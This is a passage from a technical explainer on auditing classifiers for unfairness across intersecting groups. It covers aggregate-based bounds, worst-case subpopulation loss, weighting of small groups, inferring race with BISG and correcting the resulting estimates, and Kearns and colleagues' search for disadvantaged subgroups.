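In the lowest-error solution the false negative rates are equal, so only people whose true label is negative matter. They make up 35% of the population in the left region and 15% in the right. With a baseline false positive rate of 0, *η* is 2/7 on the left and 0 on the right, so the classifier treats 0.35 × 2/7 = 10% of the population differently. With a baseline of 2/7, all the people with negative labels on the right would count as treated differently, which is 15% of the population. A baseline of 1 gives 40%. The unfairness is the smallest of these values, 10%. In the fair solution it is zero, but the classifier makes errors on 25% of people.

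The people treated differently from the baseline may be treated better, because the baseline isn't a standard of good treatment. Suppose a lender never refuses good payers from one privileged group, who are a tenth of all good payers, but wrongly refuses 30% of the rest. The best baseline is then 30%, and the people treated differently are the privileged ones. An auditor would be wrong to report the measure as a number of victims in this case.

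Sabato and Yom-Tov's measure is small for a rare disease, even if one group is twice as likely as another to be wrongly diagnosed with it. With two equally large groups and false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, their formula gives about 0.05% of healthy people. Missed cases can't add more than the prevalence of the disease, which is also small. Sabato and Yom-Tov say the measure would be high in this example, and they argue that it works for rare outcomes, where the difference between two error rates is close to zero and their ratio can be very large. The measure is large only relative to the number of errors or patients, and in their cancer experiments they divide it by the number of true cases.

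### What published totals can bound

The calculation above requires each group's error rates. An auditor with only totals knows each group's size, how many of its members are truly positive and how many the classifier labels positive. For each group this gives one equation with two unknowns:

fraction labelled positive = (fraction truly negative × false positive rate) + (fraction truly positive × (1 − false negative rate))

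These totals limit the possible combinations of error and unfairness. In the two-region example, the share of people the classifier labels positive is 20 percentage points too high in half of the population, so its overall error is at least 10%. If the classifier is fair, the same pair of error rates must satisfy both regions' equations, and the only pair that does gives an overall error of 25%. An auditor who learns that the true error is 15% can therefore conclude that the classifier is unfair without seeing any individual decisions. The auditor couldn't conclude this from the totals alone, because a fair classifier could also produce them.

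Sabato and Yom-Tov define a "discrepancy", *β* × unfairness + (1 − *β*) × error, and compute the lowest value that the totals allow. This value is a lower bound on unfairness when *β* is 1 and on error when *β* is 0, and the values of *β* in between give the best possible trade-offs. Sabato and colleagues extend the method to classifiers with more than two labels and calculate upper and lower bounds on their unfairness.

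In one experiment, Sabato and Yom-Tov labelled Bing users as having a certain cancer if they had typed phrases such as "I have" followed by its name. They couldn't check any user's diagnosis, so they compared the number of users labelled in each US state with official cancer rates. From this they calculated that the number of people treated differently was at least 12% of the number of true cases for breast cancer, and at least 35% for stomach cancer.

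These are lower bounds, and the true unfairness can be much greater. Sabato and Yom-Tov trained over 800 classifiers on records from the 1990 US census and compared their true unfairness between states with the bound calculated from the totals. The bound was typically 48% of the true value for linear classifiers and 23% for decision trees.

The bound is weaker still when nearly everyone belongs to one of two groups. A fair classifier has two error rates, shared by all groups, and each group's totals supply one equation. Two equations in two unknowns generally have a solution, so the totals are consistent with a fair classifier unless that solution falls outside the range from 0 to 1. With fifty states, the same two error rates would have to satisfy fifty equations, and if no pair of rates does, the classifier can't be fair. Adding very small groups barely strengthens the bound, because assuming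 that the classifier treats all their members differently adds little to the estimated share of people affected.

Sabato and Yom-Tov show this on the Adult dataset, where classifiers predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For one classifier, the true unfairness between men and women was 5.1%, but the bound was 0.5%. The dataset has five racial categories, but about 95% of people are in two of them. For race, the same classifier had a true value of 4.8% and a bound of 0.3%, so a near-zero bound in such cases is not evidence of fairness.

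If each group's population share may be off by *ε*, the calculated unfairness may be off by up to *ε* times the number of groups. With fifty states and an error of 0.1 percentage points in each, that is up to 5 percentage points, enough to account for all of a small bound.

### The worst-off fraction

The previous two measures start from particular groups. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) instead choose a minimum share *α* of the population and ask how badly a model performs on its worst subpopulation of at least that size, whoever the members are.

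Let the loss be a number that measures how wrong the model is about a person, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision. Let *μ*(*z*) be the average loss among people with attributes *z*. Every subpopulation corresponds to a membership function *m*, so the worst-case loss is

*W*_α = the largest value of E[*m*(*Z*)*μ*(*Z*)] / E[*m*(*Z*)], over all *m* with E[*m*(*Z*)] ≥ *α*

The worst group consists of the people with the highest values of *μ*, because swapping a member for somebody outside the group with a higher *μ* raises the average. This means there is no need to search over the infinitely many possible groups. Making the group larger than *α* would only add people with the same or lower values, so *W*_α is the average of *μ* over the worst-off fraction *α*. In finance, the same average over an investment's worst outcomes is called conditional value-at-risk.

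Suppose a population consists of ten equally common types of people, for whom the classifier's error rates are 40%, 30%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 0%.

| Minimum share *α* | Worst-off subpopulation | Its error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | the worst type | 40% |
| 20% | the worst two types | 35% |
| 25% | the worst two types and half of the third | 32% |
| 40% | the worst four types | 25% |
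| 100% | everyone | 13% |

At 25%, the people of the third type each have a membership of 0.5.

Li and colleagues define *α*\* as the smallest share of the population at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable. If an error rate of up to 25% is acceptable, *α*\* is 40% here. Every subpopulation that makes up at least 40% of the population has an acceptable error rate, but some smaller ones do not. A lower *α*\* is therefore better. *α*\* is larger than the share of people treated badly, which is 20% here because only two of the ten types have an error rate above 25%. The worst-off 40% also includes two types with lower error rates, which bring its average down to an acceptable level.

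Li and colleagues rank people by *μ*, the average loss for their attributes, rather than by their own loss. Ranking by individual loss would give any classifier with an error rate of at least 10% a worst-case loss of 100%, because the worst-off 10% would all be people it got wrong. The choice of attributes *Z* determines which groups count. With age alone, the groups are combinations of ages, and with a long list of attributes they can be very intricate.

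No record contains *μ*, so Li and colleagues train a second model to predict the loss from the attributes. They use separate records to calculate the average over the worst-off fraction and to correct for the second model's errors. Their bounds on the error of the result are proportional to 1/*α*, so halving *α* doubles them for the same data. This conflicts with Jeong and Namkoong's advice to choose a smaller *α* when the sample doesn't represent the population, because when groups are missing from the file, the auditor also has the fewest records to support a small *α*.

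Li and colleagues apply the method to warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can vary tenfold between patients. They use data on 4,788 patients and models that predict the dose. The loss is the squared error in the square root of the dose. They suggest basing *α* on the size of a group that the auditor wants to protect. For example, if the model should work well for patients aged 50 or over of every race, *α* is 5%, because the smallest of those groups makes up 5% of the data.

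The four models tested, from linear regression to random forests, had similar losses. For each, the loss on the worst-off 5% was far above the average, up to six times as high. The worst-off 5% could be any mixture of patients, defined here by all the recorded features, including genetic ones. Their average loss is therefore a ceiling for every group of that size, and the loss for the older patients who suggested the 5% figure may be well below it.

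### Whether small groups should count for less

All of these measures depend on group size, but the weighted gap has drawn the most criticism for this because it can hide severe harm to a tiny group. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that the same tolerance permits a gap ten times as large for a group one tenth the size. They add that a small share of the population may still be a large number of people. For example, 0.5% of 60 million applicants is 300,000 people.

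Weighting a group's gap by the group's share of the population reduces the noise from small groups. For a group with share *a* in a file of *n* records, the standard error of its acceptance rate *r* is about √(*r*(1 − *r*)/(*an*)), which grows as the group shrinks. Multiplying by *a* gives √(*ar*(1 − *r*)/*n*), which shrinks with the group. In a file of 10,000 records with an acceptance rate of 50%, a group of ten people has a standard error of 16 percentage points, but its weighted gap has a standard error of only 0.02 percentage points. A search over thousands of groups by unweighted gap would mostly return tiny groups whose gaps were large by chance. The weight prevents this, and it lets Kearns and colleagues guarantee the accuracy of every weighted gap in the family at once.

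But this argument doesn't require such a heavy discount. Multiplying the gap by the square root of the share would make the standard error about the same for groups of every size. The gap for a group with a 1% share would then be multiplied by a tenth instead of a hundredth. Any heavier discount reflects a judgement that harm to fewer people matters less. Foulds and colleagues acknowledge that a utilitarian could defend this judgement, since helping a larger group may add more to total welfare. They don't dismiss the weighted gap as a notion of fairness, but they argue that its treatment of minorities falls short of intersectional principles.

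Himmelreich and colleagues also argue that the weight discourages data collection. In their example, a classifier is right about 15% of a minority but 85% of people overall. If the minority makes up 1% of the file, its weighted gap is 0.007. If the company collects enough records of the minority to make it 20% of the file, the weighted gap rises to about 0.11, assuming the accuracy for each group stays the same. The same classifier would then fail an audit with a tolerance of 0.01, which it passed before. The gap rises only if the auditor takes the minority's share from the enlarged file. Kearns and colleagues assume that the records are a random sample of the population, and an auditor who reweights the file to match the population gets 0.007 both times. Reweighting removes the incentive to avoid collecting data, but the minority still has a low weight.

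*Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (Molina and Loiseau, 2022) sets separate limits on the size of a disparity and the share of people who may face it. In a simplified version of its definition, at most a fraction *δ* of people may face a disparity greater than *ε*. Kearns and colleagues also describe two tolerances in their condition, one for how small a group the auditor may ignore and one for how large a gap is acceptable, but they control both with a single number. With separate limits, a regulator can see both the disparity threshold and the share of people the company allows to exceed it.

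Molina and Loiseau defend setting a limit on how many people an algorithm may discriminate against. They suggest that an algorithm that discriminates against one person in a thousand could be called fair "to an extent", and that the company might be able to compensate the few people harmed. Himmelreich and colleagues reply that this still allows severe discrimination as long as few people suffer it. Their reply is strongest when the same small group is harmed every time, since such a limit does not prevent that.

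The other measures in this section also discount small groups. A group that makes up 1% of the population can add at most 1 percentage point to Sabato and Yom-Tov's measure. Li and colleagues say their worst-case loss follows the philosopher John Rawls, who wanted to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, but it averages any group smaller than *α* with people outside the group. If a classifier is always wrong about 1% of people and wrong 10% of the time about everyone else, the worst-case error rate at an *α* of 5% is 28%.

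Himmelreich and colleagues propose dropping the weight and testing whether the classifier reaches a minimum standard in every group, such as 70% accuracy. Their "optimist" calls the classifier fair unless the data show that some group falls short, while their "pessimist" calls it fair only if the data show that every group reaches the standard. In a group of 1,000, a measured accuracy of 67% would convince the optimist that the group falls short. In a group of ten with five members classified correctly, the margin of error is about 26 points, so the optimist would still call the classifier fair. This leaves very small groups unprotected. The pessimist would withhold approval until somebody collects more data.

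## Inferring group membership when protected attributes are missing

Calculating shares and gaps requires each person's group membership, but many files have no column for race or ethnicity. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) explain in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that US lenders could collect applicants' race for mortgages but not for credit cards, car loans or student loans. Health insurers lacked it for most of their members, because collecting it is expensive and people fear discrimination. Companies that are free to ask often don't, which Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, attribute to fear of bad press and to privacy standards that favour collecting as little as possible. Lenders still usually infer the missing attribute, according to *Now You See Me Now You Don't*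 (Sharma, 2026), a paper by an employee of the lender Upstart.

### From a surname and an address to a probability

The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines two census tables, one showing how common each surname is in each racial group and the other showing the racial make-up of each neighbourhood. By Bayes' rule,

Pr[race | surname, place] ∝ Pr[surname | race] × Pr[race | place]

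where ∝ means that the products still have to be divided by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that 0.20% of black people have a certain surname, as do 0.05% of white people and 0.01% of everyone else. An applicant with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is 30% black and 60% white. (All these figures are invented.)

| Group | Have the surname | Share of neighbourhood | Product | Probability |
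|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.20% | 30% | 0.060% | 66% |
| White | 0.05% | 60% | 0.030% | 33% |
| Other | 0.01% | 10% | 0.001% | 1% |
| Total | | 100% | 0.091% | 100% |

The estimate depends as much on the neighbourhood as on the name. If the same applicant lived in an area that was 5% black, 90% white and 5% other, the probability that the applicant was black would be 18%.

The rule assumes that surname and location are unrelated among people of one race, which is not strictly true. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Asian Americans named Kim, who may be more common in Los Angeles's Koreatown than elsewhere. The census name table also leaves out surnames with fewer than 100 bearers, so for people with those surnames BISG can only return the make-up of the neighbourhood.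 A variant called BIFSG adds first names.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau relied on BISG probabilities in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers. Critics then tested inferred race on mortgage data, which records borrowers' actual race, and found that it exaggerated the racial gaps.

### Labels or weights

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) explains the exaggeration by comparing two ways of using the probabilities. The thresholded estimator assigns each person to a single group, usually the most likely one, and computes acceptance rates as if these assignments were correct. If the threshold is above 50%, it drops anyone whose highest probability is below the threshold. The weighted estimator counts each person toward every group in proportion to their probability of belonging to it.

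In one example, an auditor knows only which of two neighbourhoods each person lives in. The rich neighbourhood contains 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poor one contains 30 and 70. A thresholded estimator assigns each person to the more likely group, so it labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood advantaged and everyone in the poor one disadvantaged. A weighted estimator counts each person in the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 advantaged and 0.3 disadvantaged, and reverses those weights in the poor one.

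The table shows, for three lending policies, how many percentage points higher the advantaged group's acceptance rate is than the disadvantaged group's. The first policy accepts everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The second accepts 70% of the advantaged group and 80% of the disadvantaged group in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% and 30% in the poor one. The third, which is not in the paper, swaps the two groups' rates from the second.

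| Policy | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood alone decides | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favours disadvantaged neighbours | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Favours advantaged neighbours | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |

To derive the thresholded estimator's bias, let *e* be the fraction of people with a group's label who don't belong to the group, and *f* the fraction of the group's members who don't get the label. Then

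rate among the labelled = (1 − *e*) *r*_right + *e* *r*_wrong

true rate = (1 − *f*) *r*_right + *f* *r*_missed

where *r*_right is the acceptance rate of correctly labelled members, *r*_wrong that of wrongly labelled outsiders and *r*_missed that of members without the label. Subtracting gives

bias = *e*(*r*_wrong − *r*_right) − *f*(*r*_missed − *r*_right)

This is a shorter form of the formula that Chen and colleagues prove. Its first term compares people of different groups who live in similar places, and its second compares people of the same group who live in different places. Under the first policy, all 30 disadvantaged people in the rich neighbourhood get loans but are mislabelled. For their group, *f* is 0.3, *r*_missed is 1 and *r*_right is 0, so the estimate is 30 points too low. The advantaged group's estimate is 30 points too high for the opposite reason, so the estimated gap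 is 100 points when the true gap is 40.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in about 17 million real mortgage applications, using only the racial make-up of the census tract as the proxy. The thresholded estimator exaggerated the gaps between white applicants and black or Hispanic ones, mainly because black and Hispanic applicants were accepted less often in tracts where their own group predominated. The weighted estimator understated the gaps. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the exaggeration and raised the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. The lower threshold did better only because two errors offset each other by chance, so it isn't a safe choice in general.

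Labels can also make a gap look smaller than it is. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) prove in *ℓBISG* that this happens within a single neighbourhood if people of the same race there have the same chance of acceptance whatever their surname. In that case *r*_missed equals *r*_right, so the second term disappears and mislabelling only mixes the two groups together. The auditor therefore can't assume that a gap based on labels is too large or too small.

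### When the weighted estimator is wrong

Let *A* be 1 for true members of a group and 0 for everyone else, *D* the decision, *Z* the proxies and *m*(*Z*) the probability of membership given the proxies. Assume these probabilities are correct. Then E[*m*(*Z*)] equals the group's true share E[*A*], so only the numerators of the two rates can differ:

weighted rate − true rate = (E[*m*(*Z*)*D*] − E[*AD*]) / E[*A*]

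Among people with the same proxies, the average of *AD* is *m*(*Z*) times their acceptance rate, plus the covariance of *A* and *D* among them. The first part cancels, which leaves

weighted rate − true rate = −E[Cov(*A*, *D* | *Z*)] / E[*A*]

The estimator is right if decisions are unrelated to true membership among people with the same proxies, as under the first policy. Under the third policy, advantaged people do better than their neighbours. The covariance is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.021 in both neighbourhoods, and dividing by the share of 0.5 gives 0.042. The estimated rate is therefore 4.2 percentage points too low for the advantaged group and 4.2 points too high for the other group, so the gap falls from 30 points to 21.6. The estimator understates the gap when a lender treats disadvantaged people worse than their neighbours, which is the case an auditor most wants to detect.

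This can happen even if the lender doesn't know anybody's race. If it decides based on income, and black applicants earn less than white applicants with the same surname and address, its decisions still vary with race among applicants who share those proxies. Chen and colleagues point out that the problem disappears if the proxies include every input to the classifier, since the proxies then determine the decision. But the auditor would need correct probabilities of race given all those inputs, which census tables don't provide.

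When an auditor searches for combinations of attributes and the file records sex but not race, the obvious membership value for "black woman" is zero for each man and, for each woman, her BISG probability of being black. These values are correct only under the further assumption that men and women who share a surname and a neighbourhood have the same racial make-up.

### Bounds instead of a single figure

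Kallus and colleagues ask what an auditor can conclude without assuming anything about how decisions depend on race. The auditor has one dataset with proxies and decisions and another with proxies and race, but cannot link individuals across them. Kallus and colleagues assume that the relation between proxies and race is the same in both datasets.

For each value of the proxies, the auditor knows what fraction *a* of people belong to the group and what fraction *d* the classifier accepts, but not what fraction are both members and accepted. That fraction must lie between max(0, *a* + *d* − 1) and min(*a*, *d*). Under the second policy, the rich neighbourhood is 70% advantaged and has an acceptance rate of 73%, so between 43% and 70% of its residents are both advantaged and accepted. In the poor neighbourhood, between 0% and 27% are. The advantaged group's acceptance rate could therefore be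 anything from 43% to 97%, and the gap anything from −14 to 94 points. More records of the same kind would not narrow this range. Under the first policy, the proxy determines every decision, so the bounds meet at the true gap of 40 points.

Proxies such as county and income can be too weak to establish whether a disparity exists. Kallus and colleagues used one or both to compute bounds on the gap between one racial group and the rest in 14,903 mortgage applications. Every interval contained the true gap, but also contained zero. They got more informative bounds when they used genetic variants as proxies for race to test a model that recommends a high or low dose of warfarin. Those bounds established that the model correctly recommends a high dose less often for Asian patients who need one than for other patients who do.

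A small sample with known race can narrow the range. Elzayn, Black and colleagues, in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, add a third estimator, the slope of a regression of decisions on membership probabilities. They prove that the true gap lies between the weighted estimate and this slope if two average covariances have the same sign:

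- the covariance of decision and true membership, among people with the same membership probability
- the covariance of decision and membership probability, among people with the same true membership

If both are positive, the weighted estimate is the lower bound. Auditors need the labelled sample only to check that the signs agree, which takes far fewer people than measuring the gap directly.

Under the third policy, both covariances are positive and the weighted estimate of 21.6 is below the true gap of 30, as expected. The acceptance rate rises by 54 points, from 23% to 77%, as the probability of membership rises from 0.3 to 0.7, so the slope is 54/0.4 = 135 points. This upper bound is valid but useless, since no gap can exceed 100 points. Under the second policy, the signs differ and the two estimates, 18.4 and 115, are both above the true gap of 10, so an auditor who skipped checking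 the signs would report a range that excludes the true gap.

Elzayn and colleagues tested their method on voter records and COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, and obtained bounds up to 5.5 times tighter than those from earlier methods. Their theory assumes that the labelled people are a random sample of the population. In practice, labels may come from a voluntary survey, such as the one Meta ran through the polling company YouGov, or from matching some records to voter registrations. People who answer a survey or register to vote may differ from those who don't.

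### Correcting the estimate

Error rates need a separate correction because the auditor must estimate group membership in the denominator too. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) shows that the bias in the estimated error rates then depends on the average error in the group-membership probabilities within particular cells of the table of decisions and outcomes.

Suppose a classifier refuses 200 of 1,000 good payers. Their estimated probabilities of belonging to a group add up to 75 among the refused and 225 among the accepted, so the group's weighted false negative rate is 75/300, or 25%. Assume the total of 300 is right. If the probabilities among the refused are on average 5 percentage points too low, 10 more of the refused belong to the group and the true rate is 85/300, or 28%. If they are 5 points too high, the true rate is 22%. The auditor can't measure these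 errors without knowing who actually belongs to the group. Wastvedt and colleagues therefore have the auditor state a plausible range for the errors and report the resulting range of rates, which is widened to allow for sampling error and is only as credible as the assumed range of errors.

*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) proposes another correction, which adds the decision to the proxies used to estimate race. The bias of the weighted estimator then disappears if the new probabilities are right, because the decision can't covary with anything among people who share the same proxies and decision. Learning these probabilities requires some records with known race from the same setting, such as the same kind of loan. One of the paper's two methods starts from the racial make-up of each neighbourhood in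 the census and updates it with the labelled people there, separately for accepted and refused applicants. It assumes that, within each race, surname is unrelated to both decision and location. Both methods improved estimates of racial gaps in home loan and voter data.

Chasalow and colleagues use a method called BIRDiE, which needs no labelled sample but replaces the assumption behind the weighted estimator. Instead of supposing that decisions are unrelated to race given surname and place, it supposes that they are unrelated to surname given race and place. The following example shows how much this can matter. In one neighbourhood, applicants with one surname are 80% black and have an acceptance rate of 46%. An equal number of applicants with another surname are 20% black and have an acceptance rate of 64%. If the surname itself makes no difference, the black rate *b* and the white rate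 *w* satisfy

0.8*b* + 0.2*w* = 0.46

0.2*b* + 0.8*w* = 0.64

The solution is *b* = 40% and *w* = 70%, a gap of 30 points, while the weighted estimator would give a gap of 11 points. BIRDiE's assumption is often more believable, but it fails if a lender reacts to names or if a broad racial category contains communities that differ in both surnames and incomes.

### Probabilities without a census name table

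Few countries publish surnames by ethnic group, and the American tables cover only broad categories. Chasalow and colleagues' new variant of BISG, ℓBISG, replaces the surname table with lists of typical names for each group, which a language model can generate. A second model scores how closely each surname in the file resembles the names on each list, and an algorithm then sorts surnames with similar scores into clusters, often thousands of them.

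The lists alone would give poor probabilities. The model's list of Asian surnames included Lee, although most Florida voters named Lee are white or black. ℓBISG estimates how common each cluster's names are within each group by comparing places with different demographics. Suppose names from one cluster belong to 2.5% of residents where a group makes up 10% of the population, and to 6.5% where it makes up 30%. If the share of the group's members with such names is the same everywhere, and so is the share of other people, solving two equations gives shares of 20.5% for members and 0.5% for others. These figures replace the surname frequencies in Bayes' rule. With many places, a regression finds the best fit.

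ℓBISG improves most clearly on estimates that use location alone. For Lebanon's voter roll, Chasalow and colleagues estimated what share of each religious sect in each district was born in 1985 or later. ℓBISG cut the typical error from 5.9 percentage points with location alone to 1.9. Lebanon has held no census since 1932, so they took each town's sect shares from the voter roll itself. An auditor without data on sect couldn't do this.

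A harder test used the 1900 US census with only the combined number of Chinese and Japanese residents in each county, not separate counts. The error in an estimate of socioeconomic status fell from 20.9 to 8.8 points for Chinese residents and from 13.6 to 5.0 for Japanese residents. This version also requires that almost no one outside a group has a name on that group's list.

The new variant, ℓBISG, offers little improvement where standard BISG is available. The researchers used both methods to estimate how many voters of each race in Florida and North Carolina were registered Democrats. The errors were about equal for white voters, and neither method was consistently more accurate for black and Hispanic voters. For Asian voters, ℓBISG's error was larger by 0.7 points in Florida and 1.6 in North Carolina.

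### Counting a group without classifying its members

An auditor who wants only a group's acceptance rate doesn't need to know who belongs to it. By Bayes' rule,

acceptance rate in the group = (group's share of accepted people × overall acceptance rate) / group's share of all applicants

Estimating such shares directly is called quantification. The simplest approach is to run a classifier that predicts the protected attribute and count its labels, but the count inherits the classifier's errors. If the classifier correctly labels a fraction *t* of members and wrongly labels a fraction *u* of non-members, then

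true share = (labelled share − *u*) / (*t* − *u*)

For example, an auditor might have 600 accepted and 400 refused applicants, with *t* at 0.8 and *u* at 0.1 for both. The classifier labels 24% of the accepted and 45% of the refused as members. The corrected shares are 0.14/0.7 = 20% and 0.35/0.7 = 50%, or 120 accepted and 200 refused members. The group's acceptance rate is therefore 120/320 = 37.5%, against 71% for everyone else. Without the correction, the rates would be 44% and 67%, a gap of 23 points instead of 33. The correction fixes the totals but doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

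In 2021, Fabris and colleagues turned this idea into an audit method. The auditor needs a small auxiliary dataset that records the protected attribute and the features the audited classifier uses. The auditor runs the classifier on it, splits the records into accepted and refused, and trains a separate quantifier on each part. The quantifiers then estimate the group's share among the accepted and the refused in the real data, where the attribute is missing.

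Fabris and colleagues proved that the thresholded and weighted estimators are the two simplest versions of this method. They compared these with other quantifiers in five kinds of test that imitated practical difficulties, such as small samples and populations that change after training. The better quantifiers beat both. Two of them also estimated gaps precisely but were poor at guessing any individual's attribute, which makes them harder to misuse. The tests covered only gaps in acceptance rates.

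The corrected count relies on *t* and *u* being the same in the auxiliary data and the real data. They will be if only the sizes of the groups have changed. If the characteristics of a group's members have also changed, for instance because younger people now apply, the corrected count can be wrong.

### LinkedIn's system

Privacy also shaped the system that Badrinarayanan and colleagues at LinkedIn described in 2024. About 6% of the company's US members had reported their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey, and the researchers considered them unrepresentative of the rest. The system uses survey answers where available and BISG probabilities for other members. Members can opt out of having their data used.

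Before each measurement, the system randomly changes about 5% of the survey answers, so nobody can be sure an answer is genuine. It also lowers any probability above 0.825 and spreads the difference over the other groups. This hides which records came from the survey and ensures that no member's race is certain in the data.

One team holds these probabilities of group membership, and another holds the results of the AI system under test. They exchange encrypted records, match them without revealing whose they are, and delete them afterwards. The weighted estimator suits this arrangement because its numerator is the sum of each person's probability multiplied by their result. Encryption that allows adding encrypted values lets the first team calculate that sum without seeing any individual result, and the second team decrypts only the totals.

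The protections make the estimates less accurate. Changing answers and lowering probabilities both cause some members of each group to be counted in other groups, which tends to make gaps look smaller. The system also has the weighted estimator's bias, so it will understate a gap further if members of a group fare worse than other people with the same surname and postcode.

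## Finding a subgroup by training a second model to predict the decisions

Even when protected attributes are recorded or inferred, they form far too many combinations for an auditor to check one by one. Kearns and colleagues instead have the auditor train a second model to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If the decisions are unrelated to those attributes, the second model can't do better than guessing. If it does do better, the people for whom it predicts refusal form a subgroup with a low acceptance rate.

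The second model must not receive the classifier's other inputs, such as income and credit history. If it did, it could reproduce the classifier, and the subgroup it returned would be everyone the classifier refused.

### Why predictable decisions imply a gap

Suppose the classifier accepts exactly half of all people. Take a group with share *a* and acceptance rate 1/2 + *β*. Since the overall rate is 1/2, the rate outside the group must be 1/2 − *aβ*/(1 − *a*). Now predict "accepted" for every member and "refused" for everyone else. The fraction of correct predictions is

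*a*(1/2 + *β*) + (1 − *a*)(1/2 + *aβ*/(1 − *a*)) = 1/2 + 2*aβ*

The weighted gap is *aβ*, and the predictions are more accurate than a coin toss by twice that amount. If the classifier accepts the group less often than others, *β* is negative and the auditor swaps the two predictions.

The same equation works in reverse. Any yes-or-no rule that predicts the decisions with accuracy 1/2 + *t* picks out a group with a weighted gap of *t*/2. In the example where the classifier accepts only black men and white women, a rule could predict refusal for black women and acceptance for everyone else. It is wrong only about the white men, so its accuracy is 75% and *t* is 0.25. The weighted gap of black women is 0.125, which is half of *t*.

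Kearns and colleagues prove the two directions as separate lemmas. In the balanced case, a group with weighted gap *γ* yields a rule with accuracy of at least 1/2 + *γ*, and a rule with accuracy 1/2 + *γ* yields a group with a weighted gap of at least *γ*/2. The first lemma is looser than it needs to be, and Hsu and colleagues later derived an exact identity that holds for any acceptance rate:

accuracy − accuracy expected by chance = 2 × weighted gap

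Here "by chance" means the accuracy the rule would have if membership and decisions were unrelated. The weighted gap is negative if the rule predicts the wrong way round.

Accuracy alone can mislead when the classifier accepts many more than half of people. Suppose it accepts 90% of people overall but only 60% of a group that makes up a tenth of the population. Predicting refusal for that group and acceptance for everyone else is right 88% of the time, while predicting acceptance for everyone is right 90% of the time, so a model trained for accuracy would ignore the group. But if the classifier accepted 90% of people regardless of group, the first rule would be right only 82% of the time. The 6-point difference between 88% and 82% is twice the group's weighted gap of 0.03.

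The same proof applies to false positives if the auditor keeps only people whose true outcome is negative, since their acceptance rate is the false positive rate. In the balanced case, the classifier now accepts half of the people it should refuse.

### The search in practice

To make the search work at any acceptance rate, Kearns and colleagues replace accuracy with costs. For acceptance rates, the procedure is as follows.

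1. Calculate the overall acceptance rate *b*. Give each refused person a cost of −*b* and each accepted person a cost of 1 − *b*.
2. Fit a regression or a decision tree that predicts this cost from the protected attributes.
3. Put everyone with a predicted cost below zero in the group.
4. Measure the group's share, acceptance rate and weighted gap, preferably on records that played no part in the fitting.

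With these costs, a group's total cost is proportional to its weighted gap. In the example with a 90% acceptance rate, a file of 1,000 people contains 100 members of the group, and the classifier refuses 40 of them. Their costs add up to 40 × (−0.9) + 60 × 0.1 = −30. Dividing by 1,000 gives −0.03, the weighted gap with a minus sign. The group in the family with the lowest total cost is therefore the disadvantaged group with the largest weighted gap. Choosing labels to minimise a total cost like this is called cost-sensitive classification.

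With "and" rules, the auditor should repeat the search with the signs reversed to find groups that the classifier favours. This second search is unnecessary with linear thresholds, because the people outside any group defined by a threshold form another group in the family, with a weighted gap of the same size.

For false positives, everyone with a positive true outcome gets a cost of zero, and the overall false positive rate replaces *b* for everyone else. In the earlier loan example, the overall false positive rate was 25% and the classifier accepted 25 of one group's 50 defaulters. The group's costs add up to 25 × 0.75 − 25 × 0.25 = 12.5, and dividing by the 1,000 applicants gives 0.0125, the same weighted gap as before.

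The second step is the weak point. A regression minimises squared error in predicting individual costs, rather than finding the group with the lowest cost, and it can fail on very simple data. If the classifier accepts only black men and white women, the average cost is zero for men, women, black people and white people. A linear regression on race and sex therefore predicts a cost of zero for everyone and returns no group, even though black women have a weighted gap of 0.125 and a linear threshold can describe them.

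A decision tree, which divides the file by one attribute at a time, may do better than the regression. The first split, on either race or sex, doesn't help, but a second split separates the accepted from the refused perfectly. A tree that stops as soon as a split brings no improvement would also miss the group. Adding a column for "black and female" would let the regression find it, but with many attributes this approach would need a column for every combination.

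Kearns and colleagues tested the regression search in 2018 on Communities and Crime, a dataset of 1,994 American communities with 122 features each. The task was to predict which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. They chose 18 protected attributes, most of them about race, such as the percentage of residents in each racial group, average incomes by race and the racial make-up of the police force. The candidate subgroups were all those that a linear threshold on these 18 attributes could define.

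The search was half of a procedure for training a classifier, not an audit of a deployed one. In each round, the regression searched for the group whose false positive rate differed most from the overall rate, with the gap weighted by the group's share. If the weighted gap exceeded the tolerance, the procedure penalized the next classifier for treating that group differently. Most runs had largely settled after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. By varying the tolerance, the researchers obtained a range of classifiers, from one with an error rate of about 21% and no measured unfairness to one with an error rate of about 12% and a weighted gap of 0.025. Always predicting low crime would have given an error rate of 30%.

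A weighted gap of 0.025 is fairly large here. About 70% of the communities were truly low-crime, so for a group containing half of those, this gap means a difference of about 7 percentage points in the false positive rate.

The experiment showed that the search was fast enough to repeat thousands of times with 18 attributes. It is weaker evidence that the search finds the worst group. The "no measured unfairness" at one end of the range means only that the regression found none, and a better search might have found some. The researchers also measured everything on the same records they had used for fitting. Each record represented a community, so the groups were sets of places rather than people.

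### Predicting the errors instead

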